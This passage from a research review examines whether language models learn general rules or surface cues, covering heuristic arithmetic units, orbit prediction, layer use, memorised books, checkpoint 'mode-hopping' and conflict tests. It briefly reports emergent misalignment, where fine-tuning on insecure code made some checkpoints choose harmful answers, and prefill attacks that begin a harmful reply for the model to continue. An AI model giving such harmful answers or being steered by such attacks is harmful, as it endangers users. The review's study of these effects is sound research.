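The evidence from inside models is harder to explain as noise. Nikankin and colleagues also checked that the models used the "bag of heuristics" described earlier. In Llama3-8B, they took the 3,200 most important units for each arithmetic operation and matched 91% of them to simple patterns, such as "the first number is even" or "the result falls in this range". When they switched off all the units for one pattern at a time, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Each answer depends on several patterns, so the model can usually still answer correctly after losing one.

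Nikankin and colleagues found the same kind of heuristics in Pythia-6.9B at checkpoints from 23,000 training steps to the final 143,000. Gwern's argument that a general rule eventually takes up less space than a table suggests that a model would replace its heuristics with the proper procedure given enough training, but they saw no such change. Switching off 25 of the relevant units in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so a separate procedure probably contributed little. The problems that Llama3-8B got wrong matched more of its units, on average, than the ones it got right, but those units pushed less strongly toward the correct answer, so its errors did not come from a lack of heuristics.

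This is strong evidence that these models had not learned column arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they were matching cues. The unit for results between 150 and 180, for example, responds to the values of both numbers, not to the wording of the question, so it counts as a partial rule. The tests also favoured heuristics. In the tests on Llama3-8B, no number went above 1,000, and the models read each number as a single token, whereas column arithmetic requires separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

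### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Sutskever argued that good prediction requires understanding what produced the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on data they had produced themselves, using Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting stars. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of the planets' positions. It learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

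Kepler could predict orbits too, from their shapes, before Newton explained them. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, the researchers trained it further on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets. By Newton's law the force on a planet is

$$F = \frac{G M m}{r^2}$$

where *M* is the mass of the star, *m* the mass of the planet, *r* the distance between them and *G* a constant. A network that already used this law internally should need only a few examples. Instead, its predictions were poor. The researchers then ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. It found a different and absurd law for each group of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to the cosine of a cosine of a mass and did not depend on distance at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the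 program recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison is a little unfair to the network. A planet's acceleration is *F*/*m* = *GM*/*r*², so its own mass cancels out and barely affects its orbit. The network could not have learned that mass from positions alone, while the comparison model received it directly. But the distance is easy to calculate from the positions, so the missing mass doesn't explain why the law ignores distance.

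The researchers also trained five types of network on the moves of 20 million games of the board game Othello. Each network's preferred next move was legal about 90% of the time. They then trained the networks on small sets of arbitrary labels that depended only on the board position. A network that bases its predictions on the board position should treat move sequences that lead to the same position alike, and should tell different positions apart. Learning Othello made all five networks worse at telling positions apart, and they tended to confuse positions that allowed the same next moves. When used to reconstruct the board, one network would get pieces wrong but still produce a board with exactly the right set of legal moves.

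So the networks had learned what they needed to know about the board to predict the next move, and little more. This seriously weakens the claim that prediction must lead to the deepest explanation, but it doesn't show that the networks only matched cues. Predicting orbits in new solar systems is generalisation under any reasonable definition, and the geometry of an orbit is a real regularity, like the gliders in Finzi and colleagues' example. The researchers also didn't vary the size of the orbit network, which was tiny by current standards. A larger one might have found the law, or might have made the same predictions more precisely.

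### The same computation in more layers

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds to the results of the layers below. Extra layers could therefore allow longer chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before. Huang and colleagues' theory leaves out this kind of depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) looked for it directly.

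Researchers skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B while it worked on school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what many later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, and almost none on how the model processed later tokens. The upper layers still mattered for the next word, but they seemed to adjust its probability rather than compute results for other layers to use. The model did not use more of its layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning.

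The researchers also compared a small model with a large one by training a linear formula to predict the internal activity of each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have had no good match in the smaller one. The larger model instead seemed to spread the same computation over more, smaller steps. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found the same underuse of layers across Qwen models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including ones with further training on worked reasoning, though it cautions that researchers still need better measures of how much depth a model uses.

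This is the sceptical evidence that bears most directly on size. Still, a linear formula can match the broad outline of two computations and miss details that decide whether an answer is right. The researchers ran most tests on only 10 or 20 problems per condition. They also found that networks trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps, so shallow computation is not inevitable. And a model that writes out its reasoning can feed each result back in as text, so it can take as many successive steps as it has room to write. A larger model might make better use of those steps even if it applies no more layers to each one.

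### More text stored word for word

Larger models store more of their training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) gives examples of passages that a 6-billion-parameter model reproduced and smaller models did not. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books, giving each model 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. In a book published after the models were trained, only the copyright notice and some well-known quotations came close to that threshold.

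Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. It generated a nearly exact copy of the whole book from the first few words of the opening chapter. Llama 3.1 8B generally memorised much less than the 70B version, but size was not the only cause. With a stricter threshold of 1%, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 91% of the book, while the first Llama, which was similar in size at 65 billion parameters, had memorised only 25%. Most models memorised little of most of the 200 books. For the fantasy novel *Sandman Slim*, the much smaller Pythia 12B had slightly more high-probability passages than Llama 3.1 70B.

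Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, warn that tests with short passages exaggerate memorisation, because a model can often guess ten tokens it has never seen. Memorisation of long passages is beyond doubt, and *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) proposes using recall of famous texts to estimate a closed model's size.

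Storage on this scale shows that better prediction can come from copying, but not that copying replaces rules. A 300-page book contains about half a million characters, very few compared with 70 billion parameters, so a model can store many such books and still have room for almost anything else.

### Proofs that nobody had written

The strongest objection to the sceptical view comes from mathematics, where AI systems found proofs for several well-known open problems in 2026. A model can't have memorised a proof that did not yet exist, and a proof with hundreds of dependent steps is invalid if any step sounds right but is wrong.

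A sceptic can reply that such a system may generate a vast number of attempts, of which only the successful one becomes famous, but this kind of search works only if the attempts are good to begin with. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps. If the model gets each step right half the time, a complete attempt succeeds about once in 10³⁰ tries, and no computer could run that many. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in 38,000 tries. A sceptic who credits search therefore concedes that the model is already good at choosing steps in a problem that nobody has solved, which is most of what the other side wanted to show.

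Checking greatly reduces the number of attempts a search needs. If a program rejects each bad step as soon as the model proposes it, a model that is right half the time needs only about 200 proposals for the same 100 steps. But a proof checker such as Lean only tests whether a step is valid. Countless valid steps bring the proof no closer, so something other than the checker has to choose which to take. This counts against the suggestion that the checker follows the rules of mathematics while the model just supplies plausible text. A sceptic who relies on checking can still say that the network alone is unreliable, but has to grant that the network and the checker together generalise.

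A better defence is that pretraining gives a model cues and fragments of rules, which reinforcement learning then turns into a working method by rewarding correct solutions. The results for o1 fit this quite well, since o1 handled rare tasks much better than earlier models but was still more accurate when the answer was a likely piece of text. The proofs cited in the objection don't rule this defence out, because they come from systems that combine large models with a great deal of later training and computing, and nobody has shown how much of the success is due to size. However, anyone who makes this defence must give up the claim that language models can only match cues, and is left with the narrower claim that making them larger is not what gets them beyond cues.

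Finally, many of the proofs may well recombine known techniques, as most proofs by human mathematicians do. But a technique is more than a surface cue, because the same technique can appear in papers that share hardly any wording, and using it on a new problem means recognising that the problem has the right structure. A sceptic who calls the proofs recombination has therefore accepted that the systems learned latent regularities, and disputes only how original the results are.

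## The view that both kinds of computation compete in one model

Forming the past tense in English requires both a rule and memorization. The rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" also works on new verbs, but "went" has to be memorized as the past tense of "go". Language models handle both kinds of verb. Some researchers therefore think that a single model contains both rules and shortcuts, and that its size, its training data and the stage of training determine which of them produces a given answer. This view is consistent with both the new proofs and the failures on unusual ciphers, but it is less clear whether it rules out any result.

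### How a network can learn a rule and its exceptions

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce the verb problem to one that they can solve mathematically. (*Physical Review X* published the work in November 2026.) Each training example is a list *x* of *d* random numbers, with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule:

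$$y = \operatorname{sign}\left(\frac{w_\star \cdot x}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The rule multiplies each number by a fixed weight from the list *w*⋆, adds up the results and gives +1 if the total is positive. For the remaining fraction *ε* of the examples, a coin toss sets the label. A learner can label these "facts" reliably only by memorizing them. The training data doesn't include the weights or show which examples are facts.

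The researchers measure how often the learner breaks the rule on new examples and how often it mislabels facts it saw in training. The learner has to remember these facts as well as follow the rule. If only the rule counted, the facts would be errors in the data.

The simplest learner has one adjustable weight for each of the *d* numbers, as the rule does. If it found the rule exactly, it would get half the facts wrong, because their answers were set by coin toss and match the rule half the time. Changing the weights to fit a fact also changes the answers on new examples. Adjusting the penalty on large weights pushes this learner towards learning the rule or memorising the facts, but no setting gives it a low error on both.

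A wider network has room to separate the two jobs. Farné and colleagues study networks that pass each example through many fixed random units and adjust only the weights on those units' outputs. As the number of units grows without limit, the results depend only on how similar two examples look after passing through them. A formula with two terms is enough to describe that similarity:

$$K(\rho) = \mu_1^2\,\rho + \mu_\star^2\,\rho^2$$

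Here *ρ* is the overlap between the two examples, which is 1 if they are identical. If each example has 10,000 numbers, two different examples typically overlap by about 0.01, so *ρ*² is about 0.0001. The second term is therefore close to zero unless the same example appears again, which makes it work much like storing each fact separately. The first term links each example weakly to all the others. These links add up over thousands of examples, which is how the network learns the rule.

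The constants *μ*₁ and *μ*⋆ divide the network's capacity between the rule and the drawers. For a network that minimises squared error, the best division is

$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2} = \frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1$$

This ratio is 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts, 1.45 at 20% and 5.28 at 50%. At these values, the network memorizes every fact and learns the rule as well as any network of this type can. With a lower ratio, it can learn the rule equally well only by failing to memorize some facts, while a higher ratio lets it memorize them all but makes it learn the rule less well. With 10% facts and two rule-following examples for every input number, the best such network breaks the rule on 20.8% of new examples, compared with 20.1% for an ideal learner.

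These figures assume unlimited width. In networks of limited width, adding units makes it easier to learn the rule and remember the facts at the same time, and perfect recall is possible only with enough units. Even a very wide network of this type learns the rule slowly. Halving its error takes four times as many examples, while an ideal learner would need only twice as many. Nobody knows whether any network can learn at the faster rate and still remember the facts.

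The researchers also tested networks on photographs. The networks had to learn a rule, telling cats from dogs, and memorize facts, the random labels on 1,228 cars among the 6,144 training images. When the researchers tuned a network with fixed random features to do as well as possible on new cats and dogs, it got many of the car labels wrong. A four-layer network that had learned its own features got every car label right when tuned the same way. The researchers don't know how training produces such features, or whether the extra layers are the reason for the difference.

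Others have extended the theory. Saravanan, in *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers*, works out when a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can store scattered facts exactly and still apply the rule as well as possible. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyses a learner that must infer an order, such as who is taller than whom, when one pair contradicts it.

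In these theories, a network with enough well-organised capacity can learn both the rule and the exceptions. The theories deal only with exceptions that a network must store one by one. A surface cue such as word overlap covers thousands of examples and often gives the right answer, so a network could learn it in much the same way as a rule. The theories therefore explain how generalisation can coexist with memorisation better than how it can coexist with cue-matching.

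A network can also contain a rule that doesn't show in its output, much as some of the subtraction models had information about the minus signs they left out of their answers. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic with up to 80% of the labels corrupted. The networks still formed a structure for the correct arithmetic, but fitting the bad labels suppressed it in the output. When Liu and Lu extracted that structure, they got nearly perfect answers on new sums.

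### Six tests over the course of pretraining

Wen and colleagues looked for this kind of competition in real language models. They tested checkpoints of OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion), whose developers publish their data and checkpoints. They ran six tests, including the sequence of subtractions described earlier, using 27 datasets in all.

| Test | Example | Answer from the cue | Answer from the pattern |
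|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answers | Earlier examples call good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive"; the new review is a good one | Positive | Negative |
| Repeated answers | The answer to every earlier problem is 83; find *a* if 89 = 73 + *a* | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | The earlier answers run from 1 to 32; what is 68 − 62? | 33 | 6 |
| What sounds true | Earlier claims are obviously true or false; does silver conduct electricity better than copper? | False | True |
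| Intuitive answers | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball; what does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| Hidden identity | About 90 facts describe Hitler without naming him; who was his doctor? | None fixed in advance | Theo Morell |

The flipped test adapts an earlier comparison of models of different sizes. Its cue is a habit from pretraining, while the cue in the repeated and successive tests is in the prompt. The bat-and-ball problem has no solved examples, so the cue is the intuitive answer. In every test except the last, the researchers compared the probabilities of two fixed answers. They repeated each test with four random seeds. Most datasets have between 200 and 1,000 questions, but the hidden-identity test has five per person, with 200 sampled answers to each.

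On the successive-answers test, the 32B model's accuracy was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens. It fell to 0% at 2.19 trillion and recovered to 81.7% at 2.21 trillion, a span of less than 2% of the model's training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call such swings "mode-hopping" and found them across the six tests, in both Apertus and OLMo3. On the hidden-identity test, the 32B model could name Hitler about 90% of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards, but its accuracy on questions that required a further step, such as naming the doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next.

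Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, gave equally unstable results. Success at out-of-context reasoning depended on which checkpoint the researchers fine-tuned. Fine-tuning on insecure computer code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. When the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on the same insecure code, some became more likely to choose harmful answers and others slightly less likely.

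### The 7B and 32B models

The larger OLMo3 model followed the pattern more often. When the examples swapped the labels on IMDB film reviews, small models kept to the usual meanings of "positive" and "negative", while large ones often followed the examples. On letter-counting prompts where every earlier answer was the same, the 7B model's accuracy stayed near 0% throughout pretraining. It also kept giving the intuitive but wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem and to a puzzle about lily pads that double in area every day. The 32B model sometimes got these right, but only after much training and not at every checkpoint.

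So the larger model was less stable on some tasks because it could do something the smaller one never did. A model that always answers 33 can't swing, so the number of swings is a poor measure of how well a model generalises. The researchers say that large models show the same behaviour as small ones, but on harder tasks.

When the researchers compared models by the total computing used in training instead of the number of tokens read, the larger models no longer had an advantage. Training a 32B model takes about 4.6 times as much computing per token as training a 7B model, so an equal-compute comparison matches the 32B model after 1 trillion tokens with the 7B model after about 4.6 trillion. The results support the claim that larger models follow patterns more often after reading the same amount of text, but not the claim that training a larger model is a more efficient use of computing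 than training a smaller one on more text.

The model mostly didn't switch all at once, although the word "mode" suggests that it did. For each pair of datasets within a test, the researchers checked whether the same checkpoints did well on both. The correlation was only 0.43 between two sets of film reviews and close to zero between film reviews and topic labels. Results were much more similar for paraphrases of the same reviews. Correlations were higher in larger models, which may mean that their reliance on patterns is more general, but most swings were still specific to a kind of task.

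### Explanations the researchers ruled out

The same checkpoints performed steadily throughout pretraining on ten ordinary datasets, including film reviews with the correct labels. This is evidence against the most obvious explanation, random variation in the scores, and it shows that the models could still tell good reviews from bad ones.

Accuracy could also have exaggerated the swings, because it depends only on which of two answers is more probable. If the probability of the correct answer falls from 51% to 49%, a right answer becomes a wrong one. The researchers therefore also plotted the probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and the large swings remained.

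Training itself might make the model unstable, since each update moves the parameters and some updates overshoot. To check this, the researchers trained a checkpoint of the 32B model for one more step, with various batch sizes and learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of the step). The probabilities hardly changed, even with a very large step. The researchers then averaged the parameters of five checkpoints, which should cancel out back-and-forth movement. This reduced the swings but didn't remove them. The models weren't short of training either, since they were trained on 9 to 90 times the most efficient amount of text for their size.

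These checks make it hard to dismiss the swings, but they don't show that a circuit for arithmetic broke at 2.19 trillion tokens and was repaired 20 billion tokens later. Xie and colleagues' account of in-context learning suggests a smaller change. Suppose a model gives three times as much weight to "do the arithmetic" as to "count upwards". It will answer almost every question correctly. If the weights reverse, it will get almost every question wrong, because all 494 questions have the same format and the same tempting answer, 33. The difference between the two probabilities would also change from about +0.5 to −0.5. A moderate shift in weight, spread over the many training steps between two checkpoints, could therefore look like the loss of an ability.

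### Choosing the data

The best evidence on what causes the swings comes from an experiment with the training data. The successive-answers test had already shown which parts of OLMo3's original training run were followed by more arithmetic and which by more counting. Wen and colleagues took a checkpoint of the 32B model and continued its pretraining on random text, on text that had encouraged arithmetic, or on text that had encouraged counting. The model kept swinging with random text, but with either kind of selected text it settled toward the method that text had encouraged.

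The content of the text therefore probably matters, not only the amount of training. But the researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they used the same test to choose the text and to judge the result. The text they chose may teach a model only to ignore numbered sequences, without making it better at avoiding other cues. The experiment also does not show what the helpful texts have in common.

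The tests helped predict behaviour elsewhere. The 32B checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens did well on most of them, and the one at 4.9 trillion did badly. After identical post-training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general post-training that included some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint withstood 53% of attacks in which someone writes the opening words of a harmful reply for the model to continue, and the later one withstood 21%. The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens even did better than the one from the end of pretraining. The gap between typical checkpoints is probably smaller, because the researchers chose these two for being so different.

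### What remains conjecture

Wen and colleagues explain mode-hopping as competition between shallow and general circuits for a limited number of parameters. The model learns shallow circuits early in training, and the text in each stretch of training may then determine which circuits win. Wen and colleagues present this as a way of thinking about the results. They measured the models' answers, but not which circuits were present or how much of the network each one used.

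Some indirect evidence supports a contest. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which they cite, reports abrupt changes in what a model learns from one part of a data mixture, both as the model grows and as that part's share increases. The share at which the change occurs is related to model size by a power law. Huang and colleagues' finding that ordinary text interferes less with a rare task in larger models is also consistent with a contest. But both findings concern whether a model learns something at all, and neither explains why an ability that a 32B model already has would disappear and return.

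One result counts against the idea that rules win because they are simpler than stored text. The researchers tested whether good answers could be predicted by several measures of how simple a model's internal activity is, or how simply its parameters respond to examples. Using the best layer for each measure, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, while a random measure given the same advantage reached 0.4. Checkpoints that generalised well could be simple or complex.

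### Larger models copy more and believe less

*Mode-hopping* concerns one model at different times, but size can also strengthen two tendencies that pull in opposite directions. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, studied contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to favor a word simply because it has just appeared. They put a short text before a factual question and measured how much it raised the score of a wrong answer that it contained:

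$$\Delta = \text{score with the text} - \text{score without it}$$

These are raw scores, which the model turns into probabilities. A lead of one point makes an answer about 2.7 times as probable as its rival. The researchers tested seven Cerebras-GPT models, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters. The example question in the table is about the capital of Germany, and each text contains a different wrong answer, but the numbers are averages over many questions for the smallest and largest models.

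| Text before the question | Boost to the wrong answer | Lead of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | 9.69 → 2.30 | −5.53 → 1.03 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | 7.06 → 3.90 | −4.09 → 4.37 |
| Irrelevant: "Dolphins are mammals." | 3.02 → 4.61 | 3.33 → 5.96 |
| Random: "Telescope." | 0.82 → 1.97 | 5.54 → 8.24 |

By this measure, the largest model was about four times better at resisting false statements and copied random words more than twice as much. Both changes roughly follow power laws, and with ten times as many parameters, the boost from a false statement falls by about half and the boost from a random word rises by about two-thirds. The larger Cerebras-GPT models were also trained on more text, but Kukreja and colleagues found the same two trends in Pythia, whose models were all trained on the same data. Between 410 million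 and 12 billion parameters, the boost from false statements fell from 4.85 to 2.06, and the boost from random words rose from 1.68 to 2.78.

The figure of four times needs care because about a third of the fall in the boost comes from the largest model's higher starting score for the wrong answer. Even without the false statement, that score was 6.19, against 3.65 for the smallest model. The last column better indicates what a model would answer. The smallest model preferred the false answer by a wide margin, and the largest preferred the correct one by a narrow margin. With a random word, the correct answer's lead grew, so more copying did not make the larger models more likely to answer "Telescope".

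The researchers suggest that one process copies words from the prompt, another filters out words that conflict with facts learned in training, and both get stronger as models get larger. If so, the two processes compete over the answer but not for a fixed stock of parameters, because a larger model has more of both. But the researchers did not look inside the models, and a single process that gets better at weighing evidence might explain both trends. A document that opens with the word "Telescope" will probably use it again, so giving that word a higher score is good prediction. A false statement about a well-known capital is weak evidence compared with the rest of a large model's training text.

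### What would count against the view

If size, data and timing together decide whether a rule or a shortcut wins, a supporter of this view can explain any score by attributing high scores to the rule and low scores to the shortcut. The view is useful only if people can use it to predict which will win.

Both kinds of computation can compete in one model, at least in small artificial settings. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on tasks such as guessing the next ball drawn from an urn. A model could memorise the urns used in training or learn a general way to estimate the contents of any urn. The researchers assumed that how much a model relies on each strategy depends on how well the strategy predicts the data and how complex it is. Their formula, which had only three adjustable numbers, predicted the models'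 outputs almost perfectly throughout training, even in conditions they had not used to set those numbers. With an intermediate number of urns, models first used the general strategy and later switched to memorising. As the formula predicted, the time before this switch grew faster than the number of tasks.

Nobody has a formula like this for OLMo3, and studies disagree even about which kind of computation comes first. Wen and colleagues assume that shallow circuits come early. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite in small transformers that learned an artificial language. Knowing the grammar completely would save 14.51 bits per sentence compared with guessing, so any further saving on familiar sentences must come from memory. At first, the models approached this figure equally on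 familiar and unfamiliar sentences, so they were learning the grammar. Later, the larger models exceeded it on familiar sentences and got worse on unfamiliar ones, the largest most of all. These models trained for up to a million steps on a fixed set of sentences, which encourages memorisation far more than pretraining on mostly new text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that generalisation and memorisation emerge at about the same time early in pretraining.

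The disagreement may be partly about terminology, since counting upwards is shallow but isn't memorisation. Still, anyone who accepts all three orders as confirmation is no longer predicting the order.

The role of capacity is also in doubt. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (Nguyen and Reddy, 2024), a small transformer had to give the label of an item that also appeared, with its label, earlier in the prompt. It memorised the labels when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items, and learned to look them up in the prompt when there were far more. The parts of the network responsible for each method were largely independent, and the network used whichever method it learned faster, which suggests that a lack of capacity did not cause the switch. Once one part has removed most of the error, little is left to train the other. Nguyen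 and Reddy add that capacity could be the limit in other networks. If learning speed also decides the outcome in large models, extra parameters help a model learn a rule only by changing how fast the rule develops relative to the alternatives.

Researchers could test the capacity explanation by comparing models of different sizes on the same tasks. If the explanation is right, then on a given task small models should stick to the cue, medium-sized ones should swing between the cue and the pattern, and large enough ones should follow the pattern steadily. If much larger models trained on the same text swung as much as the 32B model on the tasks where it swings, capacity would be the wrong explanation. The tasks would have to stay the same because a larger model will always swing on some harder task.

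If the text causes the collapses, they should move with the text when developers repeat a training run with it in a different order. If they came at the same points as before, the claim about data would be wrong.

The most direct test needs no new pretraining. Researchers could take the OLMo3 checkpoint at 2.19 trillion tokens, find the components that continue the sequence, and switch them off. If the model then answered 8 to 68 − 60 and did as well on other subtractions, it could already do the arithmetic, but the sequence had outweighed it. If it gave neither 8 nor the continuation of the sequence, that would be evidence against the idea that two complete methods compete inside one model, at least for this collapse.

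## Tests that set the surface cue against the pattern

The subtraction prompt whose answers count upwards is one of many conflict tests. It is hard to design one that rules out other explanations, since a model can fail for reasons unrelated to surface cues.

### What a fair test needs

Addition in base 9 uses the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries at nine instead of ten. The sum 46 + 27 is therefore 74, since 6 + 7 makes one nine with four left over. The surface cue is the familiar base-10 answer, 73.

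A model that answers 73 may be matching the cue, but it may also be bad at adding or have misunderstood base 9. The researcher therefore has to check that it can do the same kind of sum in base 10 and answer an easy question about the new rule, such as which number comes after 8. The new rule also must not make the task harder in itself. The best way to check this is to give people the same questions under the same conditions. If they lose as much accuracy as the model, cue matching probably doesn't explain the drop. The specific wrong answer is also evidence, since 73 suggests that the model matched the cue, while 75 looks more like a slip.

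### Reading the gaps

Suppose a model scores 90% on familiar questions, 85% on equally hard new ones, and 60% on questions changed so that the usual cue points to a wrong answer.

The new questions have the usual wording, so the cues still work on them. The five-point gap between familiar and new questions therefore estimates how much the model gains from having seen the familiar ones, not how much it relies on cues. The gap may also be due to chance. With 100 questions in each set, chance alone produces a gap of five points or more over a quarter of the time, though with 1,000 in each it hardly ever does.

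The model has seen neither the new questions nor the changed ones, so memory of particular questions can't explain its 25-point drop between them. Either it was relying on the cue or the change made the questions harder. If people drop from 95% to 90% on the same two sets, difficulty probably explains only a small part of the model's drop, but if they fall to 70%, difficulty may explain all of it.

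The 30-point gap between familiar and changed questions combines the effects of all three causes. Many studies report only this gap, so they cannot separate memorisation from cue-matching.

The meaning of the 60% score also depends on the answer format. If the questions are open-ended, the model answered most of them correctly even though the cue pointed to a wrong answer, so it must have used some other method. If each question has only two options, the model could score 60% by solving a fifth of the questions and guessing on the rest.

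### Flipped labels

In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave models solved examples with the labels swapped, as in the film-review test described earlier. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples would score well below 50%. Across six tasks, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% with normal labels and 22.5% with all labels swapped. The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing.

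OpenAI had not disclosed the size of text-davinci-002, so the better evidence about size comes from Google's PaLM. Google trained versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters on the same data with the same method. The larger ones followed the swapped labels more, and the lowest PaLM score was 31%. The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which removes the cue instead of opposing it. In deciding whether one sentence implied another, the two smaller models did no better than guessing, while the largest did much better. This supports the view that larger models are better at picking up a pattern that isn't clear from the wording.

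A model that sticks to the usual meaning of a label may be responding reasonably, since a person who saw a glowing review marked "negative" might also assume that somebody had mixed up the labels. Post-training also affects the result. Versions of PaLM trained to follow instructions were better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" but never did better than guessing at following swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on examples with arbitrary labels restored the ability to follow swapped labels, even though none of those examples had swapped labels. So a model may fail this test because of preferences it learned in post-training, and comparing models of different sizes is fair only if their post-training was the same.

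Small models still struggle to follow swapped labels. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the swapped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to chance. The study also reports that no answer matched both the true label and the swapped one, but this was inevitable with only two labels. Wen and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for larger models in OLMo3, though results varied widely between checkpoints.

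### Word problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems, and many models have probably seen its questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They then added an irrelevant remark. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

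| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 46.0% | 40.1% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

The effect of changing the names and numbers in questions is weak evidence of anything. If a model has a 79% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone gives its scores on sets of 100 questions a standard deviation of about 4 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues considered the variation between such sets telling, but the standard deviation for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma was only 3 points.

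The drops are also doubtful. A score of 92% on 100 questions has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the largest Gemma's drop of 3.7 points may well be chance. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) criticised the statistics, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Most of the 25 models did better on the original questions, but they all answered the same 100, so a small difference in difficulty between the original and new versions would affect every model. The new versions do have somewhat larger answers. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluates 20 open models and attributes part of the drop to bias in the dataset, but it also finds some specific failures.

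The irrelevant remark lowered scores by more than luck can explain. Numbers in school problems are usually needed for the answer, and models used them even when they were irrelevant. Showing some of the models eight solved versions of the same question, without the remark, hardly helped. Size didn't clearly help either. The largest Gemma got about twice as many questions right as the smallest, both with and without the remark. With the remark, the smallest kept 39% of its original score and the largest kept 34%. o1-preview kept 83%, which may be due more to its training in step-by-step reasoning than to its size.

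Mirzadeh and colleagues say that a schoolchild who understood the mathematics wouldn't be confused by a change of name, but they didn't test this with a human control group. Many children might also make the models' mistake of subtracting the small kiwis.

### Familiar tasks under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, kept the task and changed one of its rules. They also asked easy questions to check that the model had understood the change. These are results for the GPT-4 of March 2023, which they told to think step by step:

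| Task | Changed rule | Score with usual rule | Score with changed rule | Score on the easy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program prints | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Numbers must be mixed | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
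| Draw a logical conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess question has two possible answers, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing. On the other tasks, GPT-4 could often apply the changed rule, but much less reliably than the usual one. Models that did better with the usual rules also tended to do better with the changed ones. Wu and colleagues therefore think that general methods and memorised ones coexist.

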